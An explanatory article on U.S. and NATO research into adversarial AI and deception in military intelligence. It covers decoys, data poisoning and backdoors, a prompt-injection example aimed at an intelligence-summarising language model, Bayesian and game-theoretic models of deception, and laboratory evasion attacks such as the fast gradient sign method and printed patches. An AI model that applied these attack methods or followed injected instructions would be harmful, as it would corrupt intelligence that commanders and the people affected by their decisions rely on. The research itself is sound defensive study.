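# NATO and U.S. military research on adversarial AI and deceptive data in battlefield intelligence

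## How battlefield intelligence is produced and where it can be falsified

Battlefield intelligence is information about enemy forces, terrain and activity that an armed force collects and analyses so that its commanders can act on it. Software that learns from data now does part of this work, such as finding vehicles in satellite images, combining sensor feeds and drafting summaries of reports. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such software and defences against them. U.S. and NATO research programmes apply it to intelligence while also studying much older forms of deception, such as dummy tanks and false radio signals, because software now often processes an image of a dummy tank before anyone sees it.

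The problem is harder in war than in civilian life. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, notes that a military opponent has the time, energy and ability to build such attacks. Armies also most want to send AI into enemy-held territory, because their own soldiers face the greatest risk there, but the enemy controls most of what a camera can film in that territory.

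### From the sensor to the commander

In a hypothetical case, a drone photographs an enemy missile launcher at the edge of a wood, and a listening station picks up the launcher's radar emissions. This step is called collection. The simplest way to corrupt it is with a decoy, a dummy object or emission meant to be detected as a real force. Another way is spoofing, in which the enemy sends false signals that a receiver takes for genuine. For instance, false satellite-navigation signals could give the drone a wrong position, so that its photograph of the real launcher carries the wrong coordinates. Neither method requires any knowledge of AI, and every later step can pass the false information on even if it works perfectly.

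Armies also buy some of their intelligence data. By December 2025, NATO was bringing satellite data from member states and commercial firms into the intelligence cycle of its operational command, according to *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability*, a notice from its communications agency, NCIA. In November 2026, NATO (2026) and the U.S. Space Force announced a marketplace to speed up such purchases. A buyer has to take more on trust about the data's provenance, the record of where it came from and what anyone has done to it since.

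A trained model then sorts the pictures. The main U.S. platform for this is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the platform takes in data from more than 150 sources. Its recognition algorithms, trained on millions of labelled images, draw yellow outlines around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones. An evasion attack changes the input to such a model so that it misses or misidentifies something. A pattern painted on the launcher's roof might be enough. Alhajjar gives civilian examples, including pixel-level changes that made a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich and a few pieces of tape that sent a self-driving car into the wrong lane. He warns that a military model could mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one or an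 explosive device for a rock, but he cites no case of either.

The enemy can also corrupt the data that developers train a model on, long before the launcher leaves its garage. This is called data poisoning, and it makes the model learn something false. If someone labels enough pictures of this launcher as lorries, the model may report it as a lorry. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain mark on the roof. The model behaves correctly without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

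*Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse et al., 2020) was written by people working in the U.S. Army, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's AI centre of the time. It divides the making of a model into data collection, feature selection, training and testing, and deployment, and criticises most research on defences for looking only at the finished model. Tampering during data collection affects every later stage. The paper also describes a slow form of poisoning, the "boiling frog" attack, against programs that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. If such a program keeps learning from live data, an enemy can make its activity gradually stranger until the program classifies it as normal. For example, an enemy could drive convoys a little closer to a border each week.

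Enemies also have different reasons for causing a wrong answer. Shipp and colleagues, whose examples come from the defence of computer networks, describe attackers who want a threat missed and attackers who want enough false alarms to make the model unusable. Others want a particular mistake because they know how the other side will react to it. In the launcher example, the enemy might want the other side to strike an empty field, using up a missile and revealing where it was fired from.

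Researchers disagree about how much an attacker must know about the target model. A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the model, and a black-box attack with none. Alhajjar argues that secrecy may not protect military models, because an input that confuses one model can confuse another, so an enemy can practise on a substitute. Shipp and colleagues are more cautious, at least about poisoning. They cite work in which simple changes to the training procedure made earlier attacks fail, and they want risk measured over random samples instead of single striking examples.

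The next step is sensor fusion, which combines several sensors or sources into one estimate. The photograph and the radar emission together are stronger evidence of a launcher than either alone. In *Artificial Intelligence Review* (Granak, Reding and colleagues, 2022), NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) surveyed its own research from 2010 to 2021 and found that fusing many sources gives better awareness and warning than relying on one. But it also found that current operational processes had no automatic way to assess credibility or detect circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm one another but derive from one source.

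Suppose each of three sources falsely reports a launcher one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together one time in a thousand. If all three repeat the same photograph from social media, they are wrong together one time in ten, but the staff may still treat the report as confirmed by three sources.

Armies still face growing pressure to mix sources. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) discusses decision-support systems, which are software that combines data and offers assessments or options to a commander or staff. These systems generally work better with more data, so armies have a reason to combine their secret intelligence with commercial and open-source material, but each added source is another that an enemy could falsify. As an example of the risk, Bresnick and Probasco report that U.S. forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship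 after an AI system using both kinds of data misled analysts about the ship's cargo.

A person or a language model then writes up the finding. A language model that summarises intelligence works from documents, so an enemy who can add a document to its sources can put false information in it or include a prompt injection. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in a document or other input, that a language model then follows, such as an order to leave every mention of launchers out of the summary. An intruder on the network could also alter the finished report without attacking a model.

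A commander makes the final decision, often with a recommendation on the screen. Maven includes a tool that proposes which weapon to assign to which target. Palantir says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to the Reuters text published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Alhajjar also recommends keeping people in the process, because they can recognise an attack and correct the machine. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and speed probably makes it worse. Tom's Hardware reports a claim by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that then ran Maven, that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also reports that one Army corps does with about 20 people what took 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. If both figures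 applied at once, each person would have about 72 seconds per recommendation, but they come from different claims and may never have applied together.

### Deception, attack and honest error

A report may tell a commander that there is a launcher in a wood when there is none. The enemy may have deliberately set up a dummy good enough to fool a human observer. Or the enemy may have attacked the AI by altering an input or the training data, so that the software identifies a launcher where a person looking at the same picture would see a farm trailer. The model may also have made the error without any enemy interference, because it had not been trained on images of farm trailers under snow. All three errors look the same on the screen, where a yellow outline surrounds the wrong object.

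The cause matters because the remedies differ. A second look with another kind of sensor may expose a dummy, and the model needs no repair. After an attack on the AI, the staff must ask what else the same model has got wrong, perhaps for months. An ordinary error calls for better training data. An analyst who looks at the original picture can help distinguish a dummy from the other two causes, but can do little to tell an attack from an ordinary error, since in both cases the analyst sees what the software missed. Alhajjar adds that the conditions under which attacks succeed are usually unintuitive to humans, so a mistake's strangeness is poor evidence of an attack. The categories can also overlap, as when an enemy designs a decoy to fool the recognition software.

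A similar distinction applies to synthetic data, which is made by a computer instead of recorded from the world. Developers use it honestly as training material. Few photographs exist of some enemy equipment, and Granak and colleagues report a lack of labelled real-world data for military uses of autonomy, so developers have good reason to generate pictures of a launcher in fog or under nets. Fabricated content is synthetic images, video, audio or text passed off as real. The same generator can produce both, and they differ in whether the recipient knows the material is synthetic. That distinction can be lost when material is reused. A fabricated picture that an enemy posts online to fool analysts may later end up in a training set, where it poisons the model whether or not anyone planned that.

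### How far AI is already in use

Maven began in 2017 as a project to label drone footage. The Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office now describes it as a tactical platform that analyses and fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, told the same conference that Maven helped U.S. forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. This official figure does not show how many of those targets the software had identified correctly.

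In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September, and moved its oversight to the AI office. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley has said that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). This saves time, but it may also remove chances for analysts to notice that two systems disagree.

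Much of the haste to adopt military AI is official policy. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also listed test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" slow the department, and empowered a monthly board to waive any requirement not set by statute. The unclassified text contains nothing on poisoned data or enemy deception, but a classified annex may cover both, so the omission is weak evidence of neglect. The 30-day target is a stronger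 reason for concern because it leaves little time to check each new model for backdoors.

Another of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, gives the department's staff access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to Mazol's September figures, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. The headline of *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) conflicts with that total, so the exact number is uncertain. Officials introduced the service for back-office and other tasks quite different from judging where a launcher is, but Mazol said the models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks.

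At the launch, the Department of War said Gemini's output is reliable and far less likely to be invented because the model retrieves documents to answer from and checks its answers against Google Search. These steps are a reasonable defence against a model making things up, but they can also let in an enemy's false material, since anyone can publish a web page that the search may return. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents the added models as a way to get second and third opinions, but if all three models retrieve the same false document, their agreement is another case of circular reporting.

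NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021, which Granak and colleagues credit with speeding up the alliance's use of the technology. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. NATO (2026) dates the system's "full technical operational capability" to 22 June 2026, and Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, adds that it has full security accreditation for classified networks. The word "technical" limits the claim. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*, takes it to mean permission to operate, with all the data feeds and trained staff still to come. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's joint headquarters in Norfolk, also described an early stage of use. He told Janes in March that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," when the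 software was already installed at two other headquarters and due at his own that spring.

### Who does the research

In the United States, two government agencies pay for much of the basic work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran GARD, a programme on making AI robust against deception. Its newer SABER programme uses red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, to test complete military AI systems. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI, a programme on backdoors. The armed services also have laboratories, such as the Army Research Laboratory, and Shipp and colleagues belonged to a working group that tried to stop these bodies from duplicating one another's work. Two institutions outside government also contribute. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory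 does engineering and testing for the Pentagon, and RAND does policy research and runs war games.

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) does most of its work through panels of scientists whom member states pay and send, and through its own maritime research centre. National laboratories such as the Dutch research organisation TNO supply many of the experts and run their own experiments. Granak and colleagues list resilience to manipulated inputs among the open research challenges. Allied Command Transformation, NATO's command for future concepts, has studied which military tasks could benefit from AI and automation.

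Outsiders can read only part of the results. Most of the STO activities that Granak and colleagues summarise ended in reports marked "NATO Unclassified", which still require a login that the organisation gives to its own staff, allied nations and partners. For a minority with higher markings, the public catalogue lists a title and a few details, and readers need an official reason to see the rest. U.S. programmes tend to publish their methods and academic papers, but not how fielded systems performed under attack. The open literature therefore covers laboratory models in more depth than the systems commanders use.

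## Theory: when a report stops telling a commander anything

Military deception classically aims either to make the enemy certain of something false or to leave the enemy unsure what to believe. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) called the first kind "misleading" and the second "ambiguity-increasing" in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a Naval Postgraduate School study for the CIA. Much of their evidence is historical, and they built on Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), which collected more than 100 cases of surprise and deception in war between 1914 and 1968.

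Before invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany misled Stalin by presenting its build-up on the border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain and by encouraging a rumour that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking. Daniel and colleagues quote Whaley's verdict that the expected ultimatum left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies also spread confusion through a plan called Bodyguard. They threatened invasions from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them more in France. According to a U.S. Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, planners hope confusion will lead the enemy to delay a decision, fail to decide at all, or send forces far from the real operation.

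Planners usually prefer misleading an enemy to confusing him, because an enemy who prepares for the wrong attack is weak everywhere else. But few commanders prepare for only one possibility, so an attempt to mislead them often just confuses them. Even Fortitude South, the Allied effort to pass off Normandy as a prelude to a larger landing near Calais, did not completely mislead Hitler. Powerful German units waited at Calais for six weeks after the landings, but before D-Day he had also kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

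### What a single report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how both aims work. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose that an enemy launcher unit may be at any of 1,000 sites, and that the chance of finding one at a given site is 0.30. A sensor and its recognition software report 90% of real units. They also report a unit at 5% of empty sites. The 300 occupied sites therefore produce 270 correct reports, and the 700 empty ones produce 35 false reports. A commander who receives a report about one site can calculate the chance that a unit is there:

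(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89

If the sensor reports nothing, the chance falls to 0.04. Either result is useful.

Now suppose that the enemy puts decoys on half the empty sites, and that a decoy always triggers a report. The empty sites now produce about 368 false reports, so a report raises the chance of a real unit only from 0.30 to 0.42. If the enemy also hides half of its real units under nets or in buildings, so well that the sensor never reports them, the occupied sites produce only 135 reports. The chance of a real unit is then 0.27 after a report and 0.33 after no report.

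| Enemy's deception | Chance of a unit after a report | Chance of a unit after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Decoys on half the empty sites | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Half the real units hidden | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Whaley's later typology, summarised by EU vs Disinfo, divides deception into hiding the real and showing the false. In the example, decoys do the most to weaken a report as evidence that a unit is present, and hiding does the most to weaken the absence of a report as evidence that a site is empty. When the enemy uses both, the commander learns little from the sensor. A report even makes it slightly less likely that a unit is present, because the sensor now reports a unit at 52.5% of empty sites and only 45% of occupied ones.

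How informative a report is depends on the ratio between the rates at which occupied and empty sites produce reports. Without deception, these rates are 0.90 and 0.05, so a report multiplies the odds that a unit is present by 18. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The enemy can therefore make reports uninformative by getting occupied and empty sites to produce them equally often, without fooling the sensor every time. If half the real units are hidden, this takes decoys on about 42% of the empty sites.

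The same decoys can mislead a commander or create uncertainty, depending on what the commander knows. A commander who is unaware of the decoys calculates a probability of 0.89 when the correct value is 0.42. One who knows about them but cannot tell which sites hold them calculates 0.42. Knowing about the decoys corrects the overconfidence but does not restore the information lost to them.

Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten historical cases in which an army obtained seemingly valuable enemy secrets. The secrets were genuine in five cases and planted in the other five. The recipients accepted all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine finds as too good to be true. Ten cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but a general suspicion of deception evidently did not help these recipients tell true from false.

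The effect of a report also depends on the probability the commander starts with. In the example, if the commander starts at 0.01, one report from the undeceived sensor raises the probability to only 0.15. In 1943 the Allies simulated preparations to invade France that September, but the German army did not reinforce the coast because its intelligence staff thought Britain lacked the resources. For Fortitude South, the British had 35 to 40 divisions available and invented a force of twice that number so that a landing at Calais would look possible before any report of it arrived.

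### Why a second report may add nothing

The usual way to resolve doubt about a report is to check it against a second sensor. If a second sensor with the same error rates also reports a unit, and there are no decoys or hidden units, the chance that a unit is there rises from 0.89 to 0.99. Each report multiplies the odds by 18, so two multiply them by 324. Sensor fusion relies on this arithmetic, which requires the sensors' errors to be independent, meaning that a mistake by one sensor at a site doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

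Circular reporting breaks that condition. If a second analyst rewrites the first report, the new version matches it whether or not a unit is there, so it multiplies the odds by 1. The chance that a unit is there stays at 0.89, but a staff that counts the rewrite as confirmation will put it at 0.99.

In September 1944 a planner at the Allied headquarters in Europe advised that an enemy will not act on information from one source unless at least one other confirms it. The British could supply that confirmation because they controlled the whole German spy network in England. German officers could compare reports from several agents and find that they agreed, although the same British organisation had arranged them all. Daniel and colleagues contrast this with North Africa and the Mediterranean, where independent German agents kept sending their own observations and made deception less predictable.

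Language models can create the same problem without an enemy. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and recommends a response. If the exercise label is lost, an officer sees three consistent documents about an attack that never happened, and would need to know where they came from to see that they count as one report. A simpler version happened in November 1979, when a recorded attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of North American air defence and U.S. aircraft took off in response. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes.

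Separate sensors can also fail together. In the earlier case, with decoys on half the empty sites and no hidden units, two reports give a 0.41 chance of a real unit if every decoy triggers both sensors. That is slightly less than the 0.42 from one report, because both sensors always report a decoy but sometimes miss a real unit. If the second sensor instead treats a decoy like any other empty site, two reports give 0.93. A wooden dummy might fool two cameras, for instance, but not a sensor that detects engine heat. The benefit of fusion therefore depends less on the number of sensors than on whether the enemy has to fool each one in a different way.

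William Reese, who wrote the mathematical chapters in the study by Daniel and colleagues, adds a reason to keep some sensors secret. If a deceiver knows about a source he does not control, he can avoid lies that it would expose, but he cannot do this for a source he does not suspect exists.

### When the enemy chooses how often to lie

The Bayesian example assumes that the share of decoys is fixed. In war, the enemy chooses that share and can change it after seeing how the other side reacts. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, where the result of each side's choice depends on what the other side chooses.

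Reese imagines a Purple commander who receives the message "Green tanks are massing on Eastside." Green may have allowed a true message through or sent a false one to draw Purple to the wrong side. Purple lacks the troops to guard both sides and must either believe the message or prepare for an attack on the other side. Reese sets the value of an ordinary, well-prepared defence at 1 and the value of surprise at *s*. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever Purple gains Green loses. With *s* = 3, Purple's results are:

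| Purple's choice | The message is true | The message is false |
|---|---|---|
| Believe it | 1 | −3 |
| Disbelieve it | −3 | 3 |

The 3 in the last cell represents an ambush, in which Purple disbelieves the lie and waits for Green on the other side. Suppose the message is true with probability *q*. Believing it gives Purple an average of 4*q* − 3, and disbelieving it gives 3 − 6*q*. The two are equal at *q* = 0.6, where both are −0.6. If Green lied less than 40% of the time, Purple could do better by always believing, and if Green lied more than that, by always setting an ambush. Green's best strategy is therefore to lie 40% of the time, at random, and Purple's is to believe 60% of the messages, also at random.

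In this game, a message can be right more often than wrong and still give the commander no reason to choose one action over the other. Green's lies also help it when it tells the truth, because Purple can no longer rely on true messages. If Green could never lie, Purple would win 1 on average instead of losing 0.6.

Reese then varies the rules. If an ambush is worth twice as much, Green should lie only about 31% of the time, so a heavier penalty for exposed deception makes messages more reliable. If Green can find out whether Purple believed the lie, and so avoid the ambush, it should lie half the time, and Purple's average loss grows from 0.6 to 1. In the Second World War, the Allies got this kind of feedback from ULTRA, their decoding of German messages, which let them see how Hitler and his staff were reacting.

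Purple might also wait for better information. Reese finds that waiting is never worthwhile if the chance of learning the truth in time is below one half. With *s* = 3, the game favours Purple once that chance exceeds roughly 0.7. At 0.9, Green lies only about 7% of the time under his formula, because a lie has become too dangerous. Purple may, however, overestimate this chance. Reese considers overconfidence in one's ability to resolve ambiguity an almost certain way to be surprised, and a staff that overrates its sensors or recognition software could easily make this error.

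### When each side sees a different game

Reese assumes that Purple and Green know each other's options and agree on what every outcome is worth. In hypergame theory, each side instead acts on its own picture of the game, which may contain wrong values or leave out some of the enemy's possible moves.

The difference can be large even in Reese's small game. If Purple is convinced that Green never lies, it will believe every message and expect to win 1 each time. If Green knows this, it can lie every time, and Purple will lose 3. Purple can lose just as much if it is convinced that every message is a lie, because Green can then tell the truth. Stalin's mistake in 1941 also fits the description, since he had ruled out a German attack without an ultimatum.

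One such model, in *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026), simulates a fleet of surveillance drones that an enemy tries to overwhelm with network traffic. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory partly funded the study. The attacker picks targets by radio signal strength. The defender adds "honey drones", decoys that transmit more strongly and run deliberately vulnerable software. When the attacker targets a honey drone, it reports which network port the attack used, and the fleet's lead drone closes that port on the real drones. Stronger signals attract more attacks but drain the battery.

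The attacker in this simulation does not know which drones are decoys, and the defender does not know exactly how the attacker reads signal strength. Both update their beliefs as the mission goes on. The defender's estimates of each move's value then guide a program that learns by trial and error, so it does not start from nothing. The researchers' earlier model of honey drones assumed that both sides shared the same accurate view.

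Wan and colleagues report that their defence achieved up to twice the mission performance of defences without honey drones. That comparison measures the combined effect of the decoys and the new method, so it does not show how much the hypergame contributed. The researchers also designed the attacker, and a real one might notice that the drones with the strongest signals are the least valuable. The study concerns an attack on a network, not on intelligence analysis, but the attacker must tell real drones from decoys by their emissions, and an analyst faces a very similar problem.

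### How far the assumptions hold

The Bayesian results are only as accurate as the deception rates used to calculate them. With decoys on 10% of the empty sites and no hidden units, a report puts the probability that a unit is present at 0.73 instead of 0.42. A commander who does not know where the deception rates fall between these two cases cannot tell whether a reported unit is more likely to be present than absent. The sensor's error rates can also change over time. In February 1942 two German warships passed through the English Channel undetected because the Germans had increased their jamming of British coastal radar so gradually that the operators got used to it. This was an early form of the "boiling frog" attack that researchers now study in software.

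People also depart from the behaviour the models prescribe. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach* describes biases in how analysts judge probabilities and evidence, and concludes that better collection and greater alertness to deception are often not enough to overcome them. An analyst who has already settled on an explanation tends to keep it, even when Bayes' rule would favour another. In Reese's model, Green lies at random, but Daniel and colleagues observe that real commanders who have relied on deception before are likely to do so again, which would give an observant enemy a pattern to exploit. The calculated lying rates are therefore best read as advice to an ideal player rather than forecasts of what a real army will do.

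None of these models can show how often deception occurs or succeeds, because they take those frequencies as inputs. Whaley's collection could supply them, but it probably makes deception look more successful than it was. About halfway through his research, he made it a rule to look closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise, so he was less likely to notice tricks that surprised nobody. This problem also affects Reese's game, since he cites Whaley for the assumption that surprise is worth much more than an ordinary defence.

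The effect of even a well-documented, successful deception is hard to measure. German troops might have stayed at Calais for reasons other than Fortitude. R. F. Hesketh, whose group carried out the operation, compared deceivers who claim too much credit to Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and thought it was raising the dust. To put real numbers into the launcher example, an analyst would need to know how many empty sites held decoys, how many real units were hidden, and how often the software reported each. The first two are hard to establish even in Ukraine, where both sides use decoys, but researchers can measure the third in a laboratory.

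## Laboratory experiments on fooling image and radar recognition

The sensor in the launcher example reported 90% of real units. If an enemy painted patterns on its launchers that cut this rate to 45%, the effect on the commander would be the same as hiding half of them under nets. Laboratory experiments can measure such changes directly because the researchers know what is in every image. Most published experiments on military targets have tested whether an attacker can hide a vehicle, and far fewer have tested whether an attacker can make a system detect one that isn't there.

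### How an evasion attack works

Most recognition software uses a neural network, a long chain of calculations that depends on adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers feed in labelled pictures, measure the error in each answer and adjust the weights to make the error smaller. An evasion attack uses the same mathematics but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture's pixels to make the error larger.

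Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the simplest version in 2014, under the name "fast gradient sign method":

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the original picture, a list of pixel brightness values, and *x′* is the altered one. The correct label, such as "launcher", is *y*, and θ is the network's weights. The loss, *J*, measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓ *J*, measures how quickly the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε is the size of the change. Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the loss.

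Changes too faint to notice can add up to a large effect on a network's output. As a simplified example, suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and changing any pixel by one brightness level moves the network's score by 0.001. If each pixel is randomly brightened or darkened by eight levels, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.8. If an attacker instead chooses whether to brighten or darken each pixel by eight levels, the effects can all push the score the same way, moving it by 80. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar enough way for the method to work.

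Calculating the exact gradient requires the network's weights, so this is a white-box attack. An attacker without them can train a substitute network, alter pictures to fool it, and hope for "transfer", meaning that the same pictures also fool the real network.

### Altered pixels in military video

In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch organisation TNO applied a repeated form of this method to footage of military vehicles in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used visible-light and mid-wave infrared videos of nine vehicle types, including a T-72 tank and a self-propelled gun, driving in circles 1 to 4.5 km from the cameras. Mid-wave infrared shows heat and works at night. They trained a widely used detector, YOLOv3, to find the vehicles, then used many small gradient steps to calculate one faint pattern to lay over every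 frame. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. At 9 levels or more, it became easier to see.

The researchers scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects, misplaces them or raises false alarms. A pattern trained only on daytime infrared footage from 1.5 km cut the mAP at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07, an average reduction of 89%. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% for this test, but the paper's figures for each distance have a median of 90%. Random noise of the same strength cut the score by less than 1%, so the arrangement of the changes mattered more than their size.

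A pattern trained on two vehicle types also worked on the other seven, but it worked much less well on footage from a different camera or time of day:

| Footage used to train the pattern | mAP reduction, daytime infrared | mAP reduction, night infrared | mAP reduction, visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime infrared | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Night infrared | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

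Each kind of footage had its own detector, so the poor transfer may come from the different images, the different weights or both.

Van Lier and colleagues assumed a severe breach of security. The attacker needs the model's weights to make the pattern and access to the camera or its video stream to apply it. They suggest that an insider at a partner organisation could steal the model, and that someone could insert the pattern during maintenance or a software update. They consider a successful attack unlikely but potentially severe. Operators could also notice the attack, because a detector that suddenly finds no vehicles, not even ordinary cars, would look broken.

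### Why printed patterns are harder

An enemy who cannot access the video stream has to change the scene itself, for example by fixing a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, to a vehicle's roof. The patch can be as bold as the attacker likes, but it covers only a small part of the picture and has to keep working after printing, in changing sunlight, and from whatever distance and angle the aircraft passes.

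The usual remedy is to train the patch on many simulated views, with random changes of size, rotation and brightness, so that it works reasonably well on average. However, *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in which patches trained for a wide range of rotations became "jack-of-all-trades, master of none". The size of the patch in the picture was a main factor in its success.

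Viewing angle is another obstacle. *Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021), by APL researchers, examined how sensitive patches are to their position and tilt in three dimensions. APL's 2021 paper for NATO reported that patches lose all effect at about 60 degrees off axis. A patch on a roof faces straight up, so a drone directly overhead sees it best, while an aircraft far to one side sees it at a steep slant. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* cites real-world experiments by Huang and colleagues in which attacks also grew less successful as the angle between object and camera increased.

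The camera also blurs fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express this as

ρ = *Rg* / *s*

where *R* is the number of points of detail across the patch, *s* is its width in metres and *g* is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. The result, ρ, is the number of pattern points that fall within a single pixel. They use a patch 2 m wide with 256 points across and a camera that covers 5.6 cm of ground per pixel, which gives a ρ of about 7.2. The patch is then only about 36 pixels wide in the picture, and any finer detail averages away. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, it would be less than 7 pixels wide.

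### RAND's search for a hidden asset

In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked how useful evasion attacks would be in a war. In their scenario, the U.S. military (Blue) is searching for a high-value asset that the enemy (Red) wants to keep hidden. Blue has cameras, intercepted communications and synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes and can work at night. AI examines all three feeds, a fusion system combines the detections, and people review the positive ones. Blue has too few analysts to look through everything else, so if the software misses the asset, probably nobody will notice it.

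Red could hide the asset or flood Blue with decoys. The RAND team studied only hiding and left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference, so its conclusions do not apply to false alarms. The team also excluded attacks through Blue's computer network, reasoning that Red would first need to break in and could then do more damage than altering pixels would.

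The researchers began by testing how much Red would need to know. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, ships and dogs. Blue's network labelled 73% of clean pictures correctly. The team then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of knowledge:

| What Red knows about Blue's network | Blue's accuracy under attack |
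|---|---|
| Nothing (black-box) | 18% |
| The design but not the training data | 15% |
| The training data but not the design | 16% |
| Both the design and the training data | 10% |
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |

Even when Red knew nothing about Blue's network, its black-box attack cut the network's accuracy to 18%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the network was nearly useless. Complete secrecy improved Blue's accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. When the team blurred the pictures used to train Red's substitute, to imitate a different camera, Blue's accuracy under the black-box attack rose only to 20%.

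This result supports Alhajjar's warning that secrecy may not protect military models, but the test conditions favored Red. Red could alter every pixel, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures may be so alike that any substitute network trained on them closely resembles Blue's. They recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on the models it uses.

They also tried two defences, and both had drawbacks. Blue could divide its training data among several models and replace the one in use if Red stole it. But models trained on a third of the data each scored only 10–12% under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it. Scrambling the pixels before the network processed them made Red's attacks much less effective but also cut Blue's own accuracy by 20%.

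### The desert drone trials

The same team then tried printed patches outdoors. A drone filmed a Jeep, mostly from 400 feet, as it drove around a desert property in California. The researchers fixed patches up to 4 feet square to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They ran the footage through several versions of a standard detector, trained on satellite, aircraft or low-altitude drone images.

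The patches worked when the team inserted them digitally. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the larger patch cut the mean average precision (mAP) of the detector trained on drone images from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71. In the desert footage, however, the team found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

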